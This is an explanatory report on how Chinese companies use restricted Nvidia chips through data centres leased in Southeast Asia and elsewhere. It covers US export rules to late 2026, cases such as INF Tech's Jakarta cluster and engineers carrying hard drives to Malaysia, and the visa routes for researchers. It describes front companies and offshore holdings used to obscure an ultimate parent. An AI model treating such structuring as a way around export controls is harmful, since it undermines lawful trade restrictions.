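# Cross-border access to AI computing through overseas researchers, and its political risks

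## Chips, rented computing and the rules that follow them

Cross-border access to AI computing means that people or firms from one country use AI chips located in another. It becomes a political matter when a government restricts the sale of those chips to the users' home country. The United States has restricted sales of the most capable American-designed chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies have continued to use such chips abroad. Asia Times, citing the Financial Times, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance are among the firms that train models in Southeast Asian data centres.

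Some of this use depends on people who cross borders, such as an engineer who flies to a data centre, a researcher who takes a job with a foreign subsidiary, or a visiting scholar with an account on a university's machines. An overseas researcher arrangement is any visa, posting, subsidiary job or university appointment abroad that lets a person, or the firm behind that person, use computing they could not obtain at home. Compute is the usual short word for the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models.

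The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most American export controls on chips. These controls are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover commercial goods, software and technology with possible military uses.

### Why training takes thousands of chips

An AI model is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on the user's input. Numbers called model weights determine how much the result of each operation counts. As BIS explained in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), developers first write the model's structure in code, but its outputs are largely meaningless before training. During training, the model processes large quantities of data while an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. The structure is often public or fairly easy to copy.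 The weights are the valuable part because whoever holds them can run the model on other machines.

Training requires so much arithmetic that it is done in data centres. The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives unusually full figures for a model with 501.3 billion weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learned from 23.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). This took 21.9 days on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips; a single chip would have needed about 368 years. A later stage, in which the model attempted tasks and learned from the scores, took about four weeks on about 10,500 chips. For every chip that updated the weights in that stage, roughly four or five others only generated attempts, producing more than 100 million attempts in all.

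Older models needed large clusters too. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data, examined by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips over 90 to 100 days.

A developer with fewer chips can make up for it by training for longer, but only up to a point. The research group Epoch AI found that the training time of the largest language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worth doing, because a developer who started later with better chips and methods would get a better result. Beyond that limit, a developer who wants more computing needs more chips.

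The chips also have to work as one machine. At two bytes each, Beam's weights alone fill about a terabyte, and training needs more memory than that. A single Nvidia B200 chip holds 192 gigabytes, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a working 504-chip training cluster. So engineers split the model across many chips, which must exchange intermediate results throughout the run. Reflection's chips exchanged data at 1.8 terabytes a second within a rack of 72, but at 50 gigabytes a second between racks. Because training needs such fast connections, the chips usually stand close together in one building.

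### How a training run uses a distant data centre

A data centre does not need to be near the people who use it. A run that lasts three weeks loses nothing if a command takes a fraction of a second longer to arrive. Cloud companies ordinarily sell computing through remote access, which lets customers use chips in a data centre over a network without owning or receiving them. BIS (2026) said it issued its latest rule because advances in cloud computing have made it easier to use advanced American chips from places to which their export is restricted.

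A firm that trains a model this way first rents servers for a fixed period. It then copies its training data to storage beside the chips, because reading the data over a long-distance line during the run could leave expensive chips idle. Reflection's team, for example, kept its datasets in Google's cloud storage and copied them to the cluster for each production run. Engineers then upload the training code, start the job, monitor its progress, and restart it from a saved copy when hardware fails. At the end they download the weights.

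Data and instructions therefore go in across the border, and weights come out. The sizes are manageable. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs by Flying Suitcases* (Huang and Lin, Wall Street Journal, 2025) describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 15 hard drives each. Together the drives held 80 terabytes of data, which a connection of one gigabit a second would carry in a little over a week. The weights are far smaller. A model of Beam's size, at two bytes per weight, would fit on one of those sixty drives. Instructions take up almost no space, although they may require the most skill.

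The engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers. If each held eight chips as fast as Reflection's, the resulting cluster of 2,400 chips could repeat Beam's pretraining in about eight weeks. Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month (Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month*). A customer could therefore train a model of that size, which was at the frontier in 2023, by renting a few per cent of such a site for a month.

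Export rules on chips do not automatically apply to any of these flows. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data-centre company GDS, told Asia Times that China cannot import the chips, but "you can export your data to train your model" and bring the model back. Wojtaszek has an interest in the matter, since GDS holds a quarter of DayOne, which runs data centres in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, and he sits on DayOne's board. But his description of the mechanism matches BIS's.

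### Four things a rule can attach to

A government that wants to limit this use has to choose which fact will trigger its rule. The four main options are where the chip is, who owns or rents it, the nationality of the person using it, and what it is used for. Much confusion about whether an arrangement is "banned" comes from mixing these up.

The place test depends on where the chip is. It is the traditional form of export control and the easiest to apply, because a shipment has a delivery address. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an above-normal risk that the chips will be diverted to forbidden users.

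The owner test applies to the company that buys or rents the chip, wherever that company operates. Under US rules, the result depends on where the company and its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership, are headquartered. A Singapore subsidiary with a parent in Beijing therefore counts as Chinese. The test covers countries in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau, which the chip rules add. Its scope depends heavily on whether "owner" means only the buyer of the hardware or also the customer who rents time on it.

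The person test depends on the individual's nationality. Immigration law uses this test, as does the American doctrine of deemed exports, which treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country. BIS's licence requirements for shipping chips depend instead on destinations, companies and uses.

The use test, a type of rule lawyers call an end-use control, depends on what or whom the computing is for. The November 2026 rule contains one for data centres that supply a significant volume of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. It excludes commercial recommender systems, the software that picks which products or posts to show users of shops and social media, on the ground that they do not pose the same threat.

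A hypothetical case shows how much the answers differ. Mei is a Chinese citizen who lives in Singapore and works there for a Beijing company's subsidiary. She trains a large language model on chips in Malaysia that the subsidiary rents from a Malaysian data-centre operator.

| Test | The fact that counts | Answer in Mei's case |
|---|---|---|
| Place | The chips are in Malaysia | Before 19 November 2026 BIS enforced no licence requirement for Malaysia as a destination. New shipments to the operator now need one. |
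| Owner | A Malaysian firm owns the chips; a firm with a Chinese parent rents them | No restriction if only the buyer counts. A restriction if the renter counts as well. |
| Person | Mei is a Chinese citizen | A rule based on Chinese nationality would cover her, whoever employs her and wherever the chips are. |
| Use | She is training a large language model for a Chinese group | The November 2026 control applies if the volume of computing is significant. It would not apply to a recommender system for an online shop. |

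If a Malaysian citizen took over Mei's job, a nationality rule would no longer apply, even though the chips, the model and the Beijing parent stayed the same. If Mei instead moved to a Singaporean-owned start-up and rented the same machines for its products, an owner rule would not apply, but a nationality rule would still cover her even though no Chinese company gained anything from her work. A nationality rule therefore works poorly against a foreign firm, which can hire someone else, and an owner rule does not reach an individual who passes results home privately. Governments combine the tests partly for this reason, and the combinations get complicated. BIS's licence requirement for Malaysia, for instance, exempts chips for companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent, provided the exporter reports them.

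Whoever exports or transfers the chips, not Mei, must apply for any licence these chip rules require. Under the 2026 rule, the data centre's owner or operator may have to apply when a change of customers changes the use.

### US chip controls from 2022 to 2026

American policy first restricted chips by destination and has since moved towards restricting them by ownership and use. In October 2022 BIS restricted the export to China of advanced chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of certain machines used to make such chips. BIS said it aimed to keep foreign military and intelligence services from developing their own advanced AI and weapons modelling. A Chinese company's subsidiary in an unrestricted country could still buy the chips there.

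BIS addressed that gap in October 2023. It widened the technical definition of a restricted chip, which brought in Nvidia's A800 and H800. It also imposed what the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg described as a worldwide licensing requirement for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. From 17 November 2023, when the requirement took effect, a Chinese group needed a licence to buy restricted chips anywhere, but it could still rent computing from somebody else's data centre.

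In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with easier terms for close allies, and controlled the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month BIS, now under the Trump administration, announced that it would not enforce the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), points to protests from industry and American allies.

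The abandoned Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 requirement for the most capable chips into the same part of the regulations as its new worldwide requirement, and exporters began to ask whether both had lapsed. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, dated 31 May 2026, BIS replied that the 2023 requirement still applied. The other 2026 measure on Chinese companies' access abroad, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, has been in force since 19 November 2026 and also formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule.

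The US has meanwhile loosened its policy on direct chip sales to China somewhat. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, moved certain chip exports to China from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. Asia Times reports that the US government now permits sales of Nvidia's H200 there but not of the more advanced Blackwell generation, and that Chinese authorities press companies to consider domestic chips first. The limit on Blackwell sales and the pressure to consider domestic chips both give Chinese firms a reason to look for Nvidia chips outside China.

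### Renting abroad and smuggling

Smuggling means moving restricted chips into China without the necessary licence, typically using a false buyer or false papers. The offence is the shipment itself. When a firm rents computing abroad, the chips stay with an operator there who may have bought them legally, and only data, instructions and weights cross the border. In the Malaysian case, according to Asia Times, the Wall Street Journal found no apparent breach of any law. Smuggling into China is a separate subject, with its own evidence and detection methods. For example, an inspector can count the chips in a rack but cannot tell from the count who is logged in to them.

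Access can be unlawful even without smuggling, however. If Mei's employer bought the Malaysian chips through a local front company, without the licence required since November 2023 for companies with a Chinese parent, the purchase would break US rules even if no chip left Malaysia. Since November 2026, large-scale renting may also require a licence. How far this change applies to earlier rentals is disputed. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese-headquartered companies "significant but contestable". Data centres that already served such customers on a significant scale have 90 days from the rule's effective date to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

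## How firms train models abroad: travelling engineers, subsidiaries and rented servers

Most Chinese companies that train models abroad do so under a commercial lease. What is publicly known about these leases comes largely from the Wall Street Journal, the Financial Times and the New York Times, which relied on company records and on sources who were often anonymous, so the general pattern is clearer than the terms of any one deal.

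### Who signs, who owns the chips and who pays

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their latest language models in data centres across Southeast Asia. The report, which the Irish Times carries as *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, cites two people with direct knowledge. Chinese companies typically lease data centres that non-Chinese companies own and operate. The same two people said such training had increased steadily since April 2025, when the Trump administration moved to restrict the H20, a chip that Nvidia made only for China. Neither company responded to the newspaper, and the article does not specify which versions of their models, Qwen and Doubao, were trained where.

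The building and the chips inside it often belong to different companies. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, estimates that 84% of the region's data centres operate under colocation, in which the building's owner rents out space, power and cooling for other companies' servers. Chinese groups have needed a licence to buy restricted chips since November 2023, so they cannot simply install their own in a rented hall. Another company has to buy the chips and rent out access to them.

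Under a deal with Aolani Cloud, ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, which retells a Wall Street Journal report of March 2026. Aolani would own and operate the chips, and Aivres, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia chips, would supply them. Aolani was founded in late 2023 and has a holding company in the Cayman Islands. It had leased servers with Nvidia's older H100 chips to ByteDance since February 2025. All its hardware was worth about $100 million, while the new chips would cost about $2.5 billion, and it was not clear who would pay for them.

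Tanna and Christy reported for Reuters that ByteDance wanted the chips for research and development outside China and for its growing business with customers abroad. Aolani told Reuters that it complies with all export rules and aims to serve several companies. Nvidia defended the deal, saying the rules allow clouds outside the controlled countries "by design".

A company is unlikely to order 25 times as much hardware as it owns unless it already has a tenant. The manager of a fund that buys AI servers and leases them out also found customers first, in China, Singapore and Indonesia, and then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a Malaysian data centre. Huang and Lin, whose Wall Street Journal article described the engineers with hard drives, interviewed Adam Ooi, a director of a Malaysian family office who put $5 million into the fund. They also report that a Malaysian data centre had earmarked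 200 servers for an American cloud company, but a Beijing technology firm took over the lease.

The practice is older than the Southeast Asian boom. In June 2024, according to NDTV, a company run by Derek Aw, a former bitcoin miner, put more than 300 servers with H100 chips into a data centre in Brisbane, Australia, using money from investors in Dubai and the United States. Three weeks later, a company in Beijing was using the servers.

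Larger operators borrow from banks. *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of December 2026 that gives Bridge Data Centres as an example. Bridge, which the American investment firm Bain Capital helped to establish in 2017, opened a Malaysian site for ByteDance in 2022 and raised about $2.8 billion in 2025 from banks including JPMorgan and Citigroup. Garcia Herrero counts 15 Chinese banks that pledged $18.9 billion towards a ByteDance loan, reportedly for data centres in the region.

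In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tan (2026) expects Chinese customers to lease much of the region's new computing under contracts of five to seven years.

Chinese companies use overseas computing mainly for training. *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* ("The risks of Chinese companies using Southeast Asian computing are rising"), an August 2026 article from the magazine Caijing on Wallstreetcn, quotes data-centre professionals on a common compromise known as "train abroad, run at home". A company trains its model overseas, then brings the weights back to China for inference (answering users' requests). Inference can use less powerful chips, which China has in good supply. Experts told Caijing that the country is short of the high-end computing needed for very large models.

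The Financial Times likewise found Chinese companies turning to domestic chips for inference, although Alibaba and ByteDance also run services for foreign customers from Southeast Asia. It identified DeepSeek as the exception to training abroad, since the company trained at home on Nvidia chips it had collected before the American bans. A month later, the technology outlet The Information reported that DeepSeek had also used thousands of smuggled chips, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this.

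### INF Tech's chips in Jakarta

INF Tech is a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced how it had gained the use of about 2,300 of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* retells the chain of contracts:

1. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, the server builder that also appears in ByteDance's deal with Aolani.
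2. Aivres found a customer, INF Tech, for the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison.
3. INF Tech signed a contract with Indosat to use the servers.
4. Indosat then bought 32 server racks from Aivres for about $100 million. Each rack held 72 chips, which makes 2,304 in all. The racks were in place at Indosat's site in Jakarta by October 2025.

No Chinese company bought any of the chips, and none of them went to China. Lawyers considered the deal legal. Neither INF Tech nor Indosat was on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. INF Tech told the Journal that it does no research with military applications and complies with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said American and Chinese customers are subject to the same regulation.

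PC Gamer, also drawing on the Journal, reports that the Chinese company Inspur owns a third of the parent company of Aivres, the supplier. The US government blacklisted Inspur in 2023 over claims that it had worked on supercomputers for the Chinese military. Aivres is American, so the restrictions on foreign buyers did not apply to it.

INF Tech's founder, Qi Yuan, was born in China and is a US citizen. He also heads an AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai. Representatives of Fudan took part in the negotiations with Indosat, but INF Tech signed the contract. A rule based on Chinese nationality would not cover Qi, but a rule based on headquarters covers INF Tech, a Chinese company, regardless of his citizenship.

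Tan considers INF Tech's 2,300 chips enough to fine-tune (adjust) an existing frontier model, but "orders of magnitude" too few to train a new one. That seems too dismissive. If the chips were as fast as those on which Reflection trained Beam, they could repeat both stages of Beam's training in about six months, which is slow but within Epoch AI's limit of about nine months. ByteDance's planned 36,000 chips could do the same work in about 12 days. Tan also reports that in December 2025 the Chinese technology group Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips.

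### The Malaysian hard-drive case

A customer with a lease like INF Tech's can use the servers without travelling. Stephen Wu, who founded an investment fund, told AFP that Nvidia chips could sit in the Malaysian state of Johor "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in", China Money Network reports. The four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025 are therefore an unusual case, but their trip is useful to study because Huang and Lin reconstructed it in detail.

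The engineers worked for a Chinese AI developer that Huang and Lin do not name. The developer first used the Malaysian data centre in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. Late that year, Nvidia and its vendors began to check more strictly who would end up using their chips. The data centre then asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company instead, which the two businesses thought might attract less scrutiny. The developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur. The corporate registry lists three Malaysian citizens as the company's directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. Huang and Lin do not state who signed the lease for 2025, but the data centre's request suggests that the Kuala Lumpur company did.

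Engineers in China spent more than eight weeks refining the data and adjusting the training program, because major changes would be difficult once the data had left the country. The four engineers then copied 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips onto 60 hard drives and packed 15 in each of four suitcases to avoid raising suspicion at Malaysian customs. On a trip the year before, the drives had travelled in a single piece of luggage.

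The engineers loaded the data at the data centre, where their employer had rented about 300 servers, and set out to build the model. By mid-June they were back in China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's weights. At two bytes per weight, 400 gigabytes would hold at most 200 billion weights, less than half as many as Beam has.

The engineers carried the data because they expected an internet transfer to take months. They must have assumed a slow connection, since sending 80 terabytes in two months requires an average speed of about 120 megabits a second. Even at that speed, the 400 gigabytes of results would have taken less than eight hours to send, so speed does not explain why the engineers carried those home too. Huang and Lin give no reason.

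The four engineers' immigration status is not public. Huang and Lin do not report what visas or passes the engineers held, whether the Kuala Lumpur company employed them, or how long each stayed.

It is also hard to tell whether anyone broke a rule, Huang and Lin write, because several intermediaries usually stand between Nvidia and the Chinese user. In May 2025, a month before their article appeared, the Trump administration had warned American companies to guard against their chips being used to train Chinese AI models. A week after the article, the Malaysian government was checking whether a Chinese company was getting round US controls from Malaysia, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

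### What people and offices abroad add

Since data and commands can travel over a network, a company needs another reason to send staff abroad or open an office there. The best-documented reason is to set up a local legal entity, which the Malaysian data centre asked for. A supplier who checked the register would have found a Malaysian company with Malaysian directors, and would have had to look behind an offshore holding company to find the Chinese developer. The new company made the ultimate parent harder to identify, but did not change the developer's position under rules that depend on that parent. INF Tech, by contrast, signed in its own name, so a lease does not always require a foreign subsidiary.

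Firms can also have ordinary reasons to set up a local company. Alibaba and ByteDance sell cloud services in Southeast Asia, and a business with customers in a country usually wants a company there to bill them and employ staff.

Hands-on work is another reason to send engineers abroad, though only some jobs require it. Somebody has to connect 60 hard drives to the servers, and somebody has to inspect a site before a company commits to it for years. One industry insider told Caijing about spending the past year or two helping Chinese companies inspect sites in Southeast Asia. Once a run has started, engineers can monitor it from anywhere. The Malaysian case suggests that much of the skilled work happens before engineers travel. The developer's staff spent longer preparing the data in China than a cluster of that size would need to pretrain a model like Beam.

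According to the Financial Times, Chinese technology groups may not move private data out of China, so any training on a Chinese client's own records has to happen there. Carrying such data out on a hard drive is no more lawful than uploading it, though for other data it can get around a slow connection. The restriction also helps explain why companies do general training abroad and customise models in China.

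The last reason is recruitment. A foreign office can hire people who do not want to move to China and let them work close to the company's rented chips. There is little direct evidence for this. CSET's *Chinese AI Investment and Commercial Activity in Southeast Asia*, an older study from a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the most common AI-related link between Chinese technology companies and the region was a physical presence, which included subsidiaries, regional offices, data centres and research laboratories. It concluded that these were giving the companies access to new talent, but it does not show that they hired researchers in order to use restricted chips. In the Malaysian case, the only local people known to have worked for the developer are the three directors.

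### How much computing is involved

No public register records who uses a data centre's chips. The available figures measure different things:

| Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand whose builders have some Chinese ownership or Chinese customers | At least 29 of 85 | New York Times, in Faisal |
| Share of working data-centre capacity in those four countries with links to China | 32%, with an upper bound of 63% | Garcia Herrero |
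| Share of China's total computing power that it rents abroad, 2026 | 23% | Institute for Progress, in Garcia Herrero |
| Contracted data-centre capacity in Johor, for all customers | Under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023, over 2,300 by August 2026 | Structure Research, in Wallstreetcn |

The New York Times drew its count from investment filings, trade records and industry data. Twenty-nine of 85 is 34%, close to Garcia Herrero's 32%, but the match may be partly luck because the newspaper counted large data centres and she measured capacity. Her 32% covers known owners and tenants, while her 63% would hold only if every unknown tenant were Chinese. The range is wide because operators disclose so little. She puts the Chinese-linked share above 45% in Malaysia and Thailand.

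Both figures reflect commercial ties better than AI training. A site with a Chinese part-owner and only Western tenants would count as Chinese-linked, as would a hall full of servers that deliver TikTok videos. But a customer behind a company like the one in Kuala Lumpur might not be counted.

Much of the Chinese demand seems to come from ByteDance. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that ByteDance is said to account for nearly 70% of the business of DayOne, the operator in which GDS holds a quarter stake. By Garcia Herrero's count, DayOne and Bridge together hold 35% of the capacity of the region's ten largest operators, and she links both to China mainly through ByteDance. Alibaba plans to use Nvidia servers at a site in Senawang, Malaysia, backed by the American investment company BlackRock. It was also the main customer of Megaspeed,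 a Singapore cloud company that US authorities suspect of smuggling. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios has said that Moonshot AI, a smaller developer, used Nvidia chips in Thailand.

The Institute for Progress estimates that China rents 23% of its available computing abroad, which is a better measure of how much renting matters to China than a count of buildings. Garcia Herrero says Southeast Asia supplies two-thirds of what China rents abroad. If so, the region provides about 15% of all the computing available to China. Chinese companies could also rent inside the United States. Tan thinks some probably do, but that most prefer other countries because Washington can gather intelligence more easily at home.

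ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's computing supply, including what it accesses remotely, at the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100 chips, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. If 23% of that is abroad, Chinese users rent the equivalent of roughly 640,000 H100s, with a range of about 400,000 to 1.1 million. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the 23% and the 2.8 million come from different organisations, which may define computing differently.

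The clusters of ByteDance, Tencent, INF Tech and the unnamed developer in Malaysia would together make up around a fifth of the central estimate. They come to about 55,000 chips, if each of the developer's servers held eight, and most of those chips are Blackwells, each equivalent to two or three H100s for training. ByteDance's cluster was still a plan when the Journal reported it.

Trade figures show how fast the region's stock of chips has grown, but not who uses them. Malaysia imported $3.4 billion of AI chips and other processors from Taiwan in March and April 2025, more than in all of 2024, according to Huang and Lin. Sales billed to Singapore make up about 22% of Nvidia's revenue, but over 99% of the chips on those bills go elsewhere, according to Caijing.

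Chinese companies were still looking for more computing capacity in mid-November 2026, days before the US Commerce Department issued its new rule. They feared tighter limits on remote use, according to a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). One major Chinese cloud provider had discussed whether to lock in computing overseas, and other companies had asked data-centre operators about reservations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). Smaller laboratories were considering similar steps in Southeast Asia. Reuters cited three unnamed sources, and it is not known how many of the enquiries became contracts.

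## Visas and work permits that bring researchers to the computing

An engineer in Beijing can run a cluster in Johor remotely without a visa. Immigration law matters for people who travel, such as a technician who connects the drives, a researcher who moves to a subsidiary or a scholar who joins a foreign laboratory. Immigration authorities mostly ask who will employ them, what they will earn and how long they will stay, and rarely ask what computers they will use.

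### Short business visits

A business visitor stays on the payroll at home and comes to meet people, inspect a site or negotiate a contract. No local employer has to sponsor the trip. Chinese citizens can enter Singapore and Malaysia for up to 30 days without a visa. They need one for Japan, where business visitors can usually stay up to 90 days, and for the United States, where B-1 visitors can usually stay up to six months. These stays are long enough for the site inspections Chinese companies carry out before signing a lease.

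Hands-on work is harder to do as a visitor. All four countries bar visitors from taking a local job but allow some brief work for a foreign employer. Singapore lets visitors install, repair or commission equipment for up to 90 days a year if they notify the Ministry of Manpower. Malaysia has a Professional Visit Pass, valid for up to a year, for specialists who remain employed abroad, but a Malaysian company has to apply for it. The United States lets a B-1 visitor install or service equipment that a foreign company has sold to an American buyer.

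The four engineers who carried hard drives to Malaysia did work that would be hard to describe as a business meeting. If they entered as ordinary visitors, they may have broken Malaysian immigration rules, but that would not have affected whether their employer could lawfully use the chips.

### Transfers within a company

An intra-company transferee keeps working for the same group but moves to its branch, subsidiary or affiliate in another country. The receiving company normally handles the application, and the employee must usually have worked for the group abroad for at least a year. The American L-1 visa has no annual quota and lasts up to seven years for managers and executives, and up to five for staff with specialised knowledge of the company's products or methods. Japan's Intra-company Transferee status lasts up to five years and is renewable. Malaysia and Singapore admit transferees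 on their ordinary Employment Passes, though Singapore relaxes the conditions.

The L-1 route suits a Chinese technology group well because the group can send someone who already knows its code. To obtain an L-1, a company must prove that the American office and the foreign employer belong to the same group. A Chinese group therefore gives the immigration agency evidence of the same ownership link that would bring a subsidiary under BIS's chip rules, but that agency does not decide chip licences.

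### Sponsored work permits in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan

Most foreign professionals working in Singapore need an Employment Pass, which their employer applies for. The first pass usually lasts two years and renewals last three, with five-year passes for some technology jobs. According to the Ministry of Manpower's *Eligibility for Employment Pass*, the first requirement is a minimum salary that rises with age. Outside financial services, it is S$5,600 a month at age 23 and S$10,700 from age 45. For new applications from 1 January 2027, these minimums rise to S$6,000 and S$11,500.

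Unless exempt, the applicant then needs 40 points under a system called COMPASS. Two of its criteria concern the applicant, two concern the firm's workforce, and two give bonus points. The ministry counts a firm's professionals, managers, executives and technicians, all called "professionals" here.

| Criterion | 20 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Salary, compared with local professionals in the sector | 90th percentile or above | 65th to below 90th percentile |
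| Qualifications | Degree from a top-tier institution | Any other degree |
| Share of the firm's professionals who have the applicant's nationality | Under 5% | 5% to under 25% |
| Firm's share of local professionals, compared with its sector | 50th percentile or above | 20th to below 50th percentile |
| Job on the official shortage list | Full bonus | Reduced bonus, if a third or more of the firm's professionals have the applicant's nationality |
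| Firm in an approved investment or workforce programme | Not available | Yes |

The nationality criterion puts a Chinese subsidiary that hires mainly from China at a disadvantage, but its stated purpose is a diverse workforce, and it would equally disadvantage a French bank staffed mainly by French nationals. It has little effect on small firms, because a company with fewer than 25 professionals automatically gets 10 points for nationality and another 10 for local staff, half of what its applicant needs. A newly registered subsidiary with a handful of engineers, the kind that would most interest an export-control official, can therefore meet the requirements more easily than an established one staffed mainly from one country.

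AI researchers are also well paid. Ang (2026) reports in *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* that Chinese technology groups there can pay people with AI doctorates between $150,000 and $273,000 a year, or roughly S$16,000 to S$29,000 a month at the article's exchange rate. The ministry waives COMPASS for anyone with a fixed monthly salary of at least S$22,500, so the best paid may skip the test if enough of their package is fixed. It also waives the test for employees transferred from a group's overseas offices and for jobs of a month or less. The salary benchmarks used to award points will generally rise in January 2027, according to EY's *Singapore updates salary benchmarks for Employment Pass applications* (2026), but researchers on such pay would still be well above them.

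When an applicant needs the shortage-list points, the ministry checks their duties, experience and qualifications, and a successful applicant cannot change occupation without a fresh assessment. None of the criteria concerns the chips the applicant will use, the customer for the model or the employer's ultimate parent company.

The employer applies for Malaysia's Employment Pass, and the salary determines the category and the maximum length of employment. Since June 2026 the lowest category has required a salary of at least RM5,000 a month and the highest at least RM20,000. Japan has an ordinary work status for engineers and other specialists, and a faster one, Highly Skilled Professional, for applicants who score 70 points on education, experience, salary and similar criteria. The faster status gives a five-year stay but ties the holder to a named organisation.

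### The H-1B and the American charge on new petitions

The H-1B is the main American visa for skilled jobs that require a degree. Wiseman (2026) writes in *What to know about Trump's $100,000 fee on H-1B visas* that technology companies use it to fill vacancies and universities use it to attract leading researchers. Critics say employers have also used it to replace American workers. The visa lasts three years and can normally be extended to six. According to the Department of Labor, employers must pay H-1B workers the prevailing local wage or what they pay comparable staff, whichever is higher.

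Congress limits new H-1Bs to 85,000 a year, including 20,000 for people with advanced American degrees. Demand usually exceeds that, so US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that decides petitions, holds a lottery. Since February 2026 the lottery has favoured better-paid jobs, which should help AI researchers. Universities and non-profit research organisations are exempt from the limit.

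In September 2025 President Trump announced a $100,000 charge on new H-1B petitions. It applied to petitions filed from 21 September, including those for workers who were outside the country without a valid H-1B visa, as Foster Global's *USCIS Provides Updated Guidance Regarding $100,000 Payment Requirement for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2025) explains. The charge has had a confusing year since:

- On 8 June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin ruled for 20 states that had challenged the charge, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026). The judge found that the administration needed approval from Congress.
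- On 24 July an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling, reports Raymond (2026), in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*. Some accounts describe this as upholding the ruling, but the court decided only that the ruling would stand while the government appealed.
- The Department of Homeland Security then said it would not collect the money while the ruling stood, but planned to if the courts lifted it, according to Adams and Reese's *Yet Another $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee Update* (2026).
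- On 18 September Trump extended the charge to 21 September 2027, as The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026) reports.

A California judge has also set aside the policies implementing the $100,000 H-1B charge, ruling that the agencies ignored rulemaking procedure, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*. Employers face a charge that the president has renewed but two courts have rejected.

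In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security also proposed, through ordinary rulemaking, a separate fee of $103,265 on every H-1B petition that counts towards the annual limit. USCIS's *DHS Proposes Additional H-1B Fee* (2026) describes the fee as a way to recover the cost of running the immigration system. Universities would not have to pay it, according to Brown University's notice to staff, *DHS Proposed Rule* (2026). No final rule has followed.

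The proposed fee of $103,265 would be a serious obstacle for a start-up that wants to hire one graduate, but a minor expense for a company that wants computing. It would buy between two and three chips at the roughly $43,000 each that Indosat paid for INF Tech's cluster. The fee is more likely to affect where researchers go, since a university post or an L-1 transfer would avoid it.

Whetstone (2026) reports in *Major Litigation Update* that USCIS also stopped processing applications from nationals of 39 countries, until a court struck down the freeze in June 2026. The 39 countries did not include China.

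### Talent visas

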